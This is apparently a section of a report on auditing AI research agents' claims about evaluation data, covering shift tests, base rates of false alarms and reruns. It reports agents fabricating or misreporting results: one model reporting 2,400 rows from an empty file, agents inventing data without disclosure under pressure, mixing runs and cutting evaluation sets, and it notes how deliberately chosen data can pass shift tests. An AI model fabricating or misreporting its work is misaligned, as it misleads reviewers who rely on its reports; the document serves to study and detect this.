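A harmless change can also cause a rejection. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this in *AgentProv* when they tested Model Equality Testing on models with an added system prompt, a set of instructions that a provider places before the customer's prompt. The added instructions change the text, and Model Equality Testing rejected in 67% of these cases although the model was the advertised one. AgentProv instead compares which tool a model chooses when several would do the job equally well, such as three calendar programs.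 It rejected in only 7% of these cases, and both methods told apart all 630 pairs of different models.

If an agent resized or recompressed a benchmark's images without saying so, a test on raw pixels would have a similar problem. A test on the labels would not be affected by these changes, but it would also not detect whether the agent had replaced the images with others that have the same labels.

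## What a test result proves about the agent's claim

When a shift test rejects, the auditor has evidence that the data in the agent's log differ from the auditor's copy of the evaluation set by more than honest sampling would explain. To conclude that the agent did not use the set it named, the auditor needs five further premises:

1. The auditor's copy is the version of the set that the agent named.
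2. The agent computed the reported score on the logged data.
3. Honest use means using the full set or a random subset of it.
4. No processing or filtering that the agent disclosed explains the difference.
5. The false-positive rate is as low as the auditor believes, counting every test and every audit.

If any of them is false, an honest report can fail the test.

### The reference set and the logged data

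Many benchmarks exist in several editions, and most have separate training and test parts. If an agent scores its method on the official MNIST test images and the auditor loads the official training images as the reference, the statistical test will probably detect a shift, because Rabanser and colleagues found that the two parts differ. The agent's claim would still be true, and the error would be the auditor's choice of reference. The auditor can identify the right copy from a version number or file hash in the evaluation log.

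The logged data may come from a different run than the score. For example, an agent might try its code on 100 rows, then evaluate on all 10,000, but save only the log of the trial. A rejection would then be correct for the trial but not for the run reported in the paper. Agents do mix up their runs. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by AI research agents and found 53 results without proper support. In 47 of these cases, the number was in the agent's files but came from another experiment, metric or run. One agent reported the result of a single run as an average over three.

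Finding the reported score somewhere in the files therefore proves little. In one submission, 0.1000 appeared 24 times, and the entry that best matched the paper's sentence was a configuration setting.

A log can also be false. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave agents tasks that they could not complete honestly. In one task, the file of sensor readings contained column names but no data. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows and gave their average vibration and temperature. An auditor with only that log would have no reason to doubt that the rows existed.

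One check is to recompute the score from the logged predictions and labels. If the result differs from the score in the paper, either the log belongs to another run or the agent misreported the score. A match is good evidence that the reported score came from the logged run, but not proof, since two evaluations of an 80% accurate method on separate random subsets of 500 rows give exactly the same score about 3% of the time. A run number stored with the rows, the predictions and the score would show whether they belong together.

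If the agent could have edited the files, the auditor needs records outside the agent's control. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit protocol in which an independent authority anchors the records before the run starts. This exposes altered evidence and runs the agent left out.

### Selection and disclosed processing

An honest agent may end up with a subset that is not random. Suppose an agent draws questions at random from a benchmark of 10,000, but runs out of time on the longest 8% and reports its score on the 1,000 questions it finished. All of these fall below the length cut-off, compared with 92% of the benchmark, so the KS gap in question length is at least 0.08. The threshold is about 0.04, so the test rejects every time, even though every scored question came from the named set.

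The rejection reveals a problem, because long questions may be harder and the score may be too high. But it suggests that the agent used an unrepresentative part of the benchmark, not that it used other data. The selection code, its random seed and a list of the rows that failed would show which happened.

If the agent disclosed a filter, the auditor has to apply the same filter to the reference set. Wang and colleagues do not count a documented change as a mismatch if the agent also updated the method description and conclusions to fit. Requiring these updates matters because agents often disclose a problem without acting on it. Yang and colleagues observed that agents would mention a limitation in one section but leave the main findings, tables and recommendations unchanged. An abstract that reports a benchmark score is still wrong if the agent used synthetic data and disclosed it only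 in an appendix.

The auditor can determine whether the disclosed steps explain the whole difference by running the preprocessing code on the claimed set and looking for a match.

The record needed to check a claim often does not exist. Wang and colleagues call such a claim unverifiable, which they distinguish from a confirmed mismatch. Ning and colleagues allow a verdict of "inconclusive" but require the auditor to state whether the reason is an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty.

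Distinguishing an unconfirmed claim from a false one prevents many false accusations. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that certifies a number in a paper only if it finds the same value in a result file with a matching context. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but they could also trace many of those it did not certify, an estimated 57% in one sample of papers and 72% in another. A reader who treated "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong about most of the uncertified numbers in both samples.

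### False alarms over many audits

Even a perfectly calibrated test produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 1,000 honest reports at the 5% level, about 50 will fail. Running several tests on each report without a correction adds more false alarms.

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common changed evaluation sets are. If a fraction π of the reports used a changed set, and the test has power w and false-positive rate α, then

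share of true alarms = πw / (πw + (1 − π)α)

The table applies this to 1,000 reports, assuming every changed set is like the one in the worked example, where the agent removed half of one class and logged 500 labels. The chi-squared test then has about 70% power at the 5% level and about 15% at the 0.1% level.

| Reports with a changed set | True alarms, 5% level | False alarms, 5% level | Share of alarms that are true, 5% level | Share of alarms that are true, 0.1% level |
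|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 7 | 50 | 12% | 60% |
| 50 | 35 | 48 | 42% | 89% |
| 175 | 123 | 41 | 75% | 97% |

If only 1% of the reports used a changed set, seven out of eight alarms at the 5% level would be false accusations. The p-value does not reflect this because its calculation does not include how common changed sets are.

The last row corresponds to the experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which 7 of 40 runs did not use the benchmark as provided. With only 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 33%. The runs also came from two systems working on one invented task, and some of the papers may have disclosed the change.

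The base rate can depend heavily on the agent's instructions. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, seven language models had to write reports from empty or badly incomplete data, with three tasks and three runs of each. When the instructions forbade stopping or reporting failure, the agents invented data without disclosing it in 13 of 63 runs (20.6%). Without those instructions, they did so in 2 of 63 (3.2%). For a test with 70% power at the 5% level, the share of alarms that are true would be 78% at the first rate and 32% at the second. These tasks left no honest way to produce the report, so neither rate is an estimate for ordinary research projects. But an auditor who applies a base rate from one system or set of instructions to another can be badly wrong.

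The Bonferroni correction would keep the chance of any false alarm among 1,000 audits at or below 5% by running each test at the 0.005% level. To reach such a small p-value, the auditor would have to simulate about 20,000 random subsets for each report. The power in the worked example would also fall from about 70% to about 3%, so the auditor would miss nearly all the changed sets.

A more practical approach is to treat an alarm at the 5% level as a reason to ask for more records. If 10 of 1,000 reports used changed sets, the auditor would have to match rows or rerun the method for about 57 reports instead of all 1,000, and would still find 7 of the 10 changed sets.

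Whatever significance level the auditor chooses, the auditor has to count every audit, including those that did not lead to a rejection. In the protocol by Ning and colleagues, every confirmatory audit that starts uses part of an error budget fixed in advance, even if it is never finished. Without this rule, an auditor could run hundreds of audits, publish the three most striking rejections and describe each as a single test at the 5% level.

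### What a test can miss

If a shift test doesn't reject, that doesn't show that the agent used the data it named. The table lists four departures from the named data that a shift test can miss, for a method that is right on 80% of a benchmark's 10,000 rows. The last column is based on the assumption that the method gives the same answers each time.

| What the agent did | Why a shift test can miss it | What a rerun on the full claimed set shows |
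|---|---|---|
| Scored a random subset of 500 rows but claimed the full set | The null hypothesis allows any random subset | A score of 80%, typically one or two points from the reported one |
| Exchanged 100 of the 10,000 rows for similar ones | No domain classifier can exceed 50.5% accuracy | A difference of at most one point |
| Changed the labels of 500 rows to the method's wrong answers | The inputs are identical | A score of 80% instead of the reported 85% |
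| Claimed a random subset of 1,000 rows but chose 900 that the method gets right and 100 that it gets wrong | The inputs may look like those of a random subset | A score of 80% instead of the reported 90% |

For the random subset, a test result of no shift is correct, because the rows follow the distribution of the claimed set. The claim is false only about the number of rows, which the auditor can count if the log lists them.

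A test on the input-label pairs might detect the changed labels, but 500 changes among 10,000 rows is a small shift. The rerun easily reveals the changes if the auditor uses the original labels.

In the last case, the reported accuracy is about eight standard errors above the accuracy expected on a random subset. An auditor who knows that the method scores 80% on the full set would easily notice the difference, but the inputs and labels may show no sign of it. A test on the method's softmax outputs is more likely to detect it, since classifiers are usually more confident about the rows they get right.

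Rabanser and colleagues state that their approach is not a defence against worst-case adversarial attacks, and auditors should not expect a shift test to stop someone who deliberately chooses data to pass it.

### How closely a rerun has to agree

The table assumes that the method repeats its answers exactly, but few methods do. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a company runs a language model as advertised, cites an experiment that gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times. The model always chose the most probable token, with no deliberate randomness, but still produced 80 different answers. The order in which a computer adds numbers affects the rounding, and this order can change with the hardware and how busy the server is.

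The auditor therefore has to measure how much honest reruns differ. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, two honest runs will differ by 1.4 points or more about 5% of the time. A rerun would then still expose the changed labels and the selected rows in the table, but not the 100 exchanged rows. It would expose the undisclosed random subset only if that subset's score was unusually high or low.

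For language models, the auditor can compare more precisely by replaying the logged answers. Karvonen and colleagues feed each prompt and its answer into a trusted copy of the model and compute which token the copy would have chosen at every position. If the copy uses the same random seed as the original run, more than 98% of the tokens match. Far fewer changes can go undetected this way than with an MMD test on the answers, because many different answers fit the same distribution, while a fixed seed allows almost only one.

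The test's threshold is set using runs on trusted hardware, with results pooled if several types of hardware are acceptable. Pooling prevents false alarms but reduces the test's power. For one model, differences between two types of graphics processor made it harder to detect a small change in the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens.

A successful replay shows that the advertised model plausibly gave those answers to those prompts. The auditor still has to check that the prompts came from the claimed set and that the reported score came from those answers.

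### Difference and intent

Even if all five premises hold, the test result does not show whether a discrepancy came from a bug, a shortcut or deception. Suppose the set the agent used lacks half of one class. A loading program may have stopped at a damaged file, the agent may have cut the data to save time, or it may have removed rows because the method did badly on them. The same rows can be missing in all three cases, and the test would then give the same p-value.

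A test can reject because of a bug, even when nobody intended to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the model from choosing the most probable tokens, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A customer who tested these answers against the advertised model's would have been right to conclude that they differed, but wrong to infer fraud.

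An agent may state a reason for a shortcut in its log, such as the faster prototyping that Agent Laboratory mentioned. Luo and colleagues attribute similar behaviour in The AI Scientist v2 to internal feedback that favours quick, high-scoring solutions. This is plausible, but they did not change the feedback to see whether the behaviour stopped.

The failures that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined also look more like poor record-keeping than cheating. They analysed an automated judge's verdicts on 135 papers by nine agents. The judge found that the code did not match the paper in 52% of the cases where that criterion applied, and found hard-coded results in 1% of the cases where that one did. People found no source in the files for six of the 53 unsupported numbers, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not call even these fabricated. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated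 others without saving them.

How many papers pass also depends on how strict the judge is. The original judge passed 6 of 30 papers on integrity, while a second judge, which used a different language model and software, passed 12 of the same 30.

Evidence about intent has to come from what the agent did before it wrote the paper. In one task by Yang and colleagues, a shop had set its advertising budgets based on earlier sales, so a simple analysis could not show how much advertising raised sales. In a code comment, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted a possible way to deal with this, but it then used a simpler method and reported a return of about 1,099%. The comment suggests that the agent had noticed the problem, though it does not show that the agent meant to mislead anyone. Neither the final report nor a test on the data could show that the agent had noticed.

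An auditor who can rerun the agent can learn more by changing one condition at a time. When Yang and colleagues removed the instructions against stopping, the agents invented data almost as often, in 35 of 63 runs instead of 36, but they nearly always disclosed it. The pressure to finish therefore mainly affected whether the agents disclosed the invented data. A similar experiment could test whether an agent still cuts its evaluation set when the full set takes no longer to run, or when the smaller set would lower its score.
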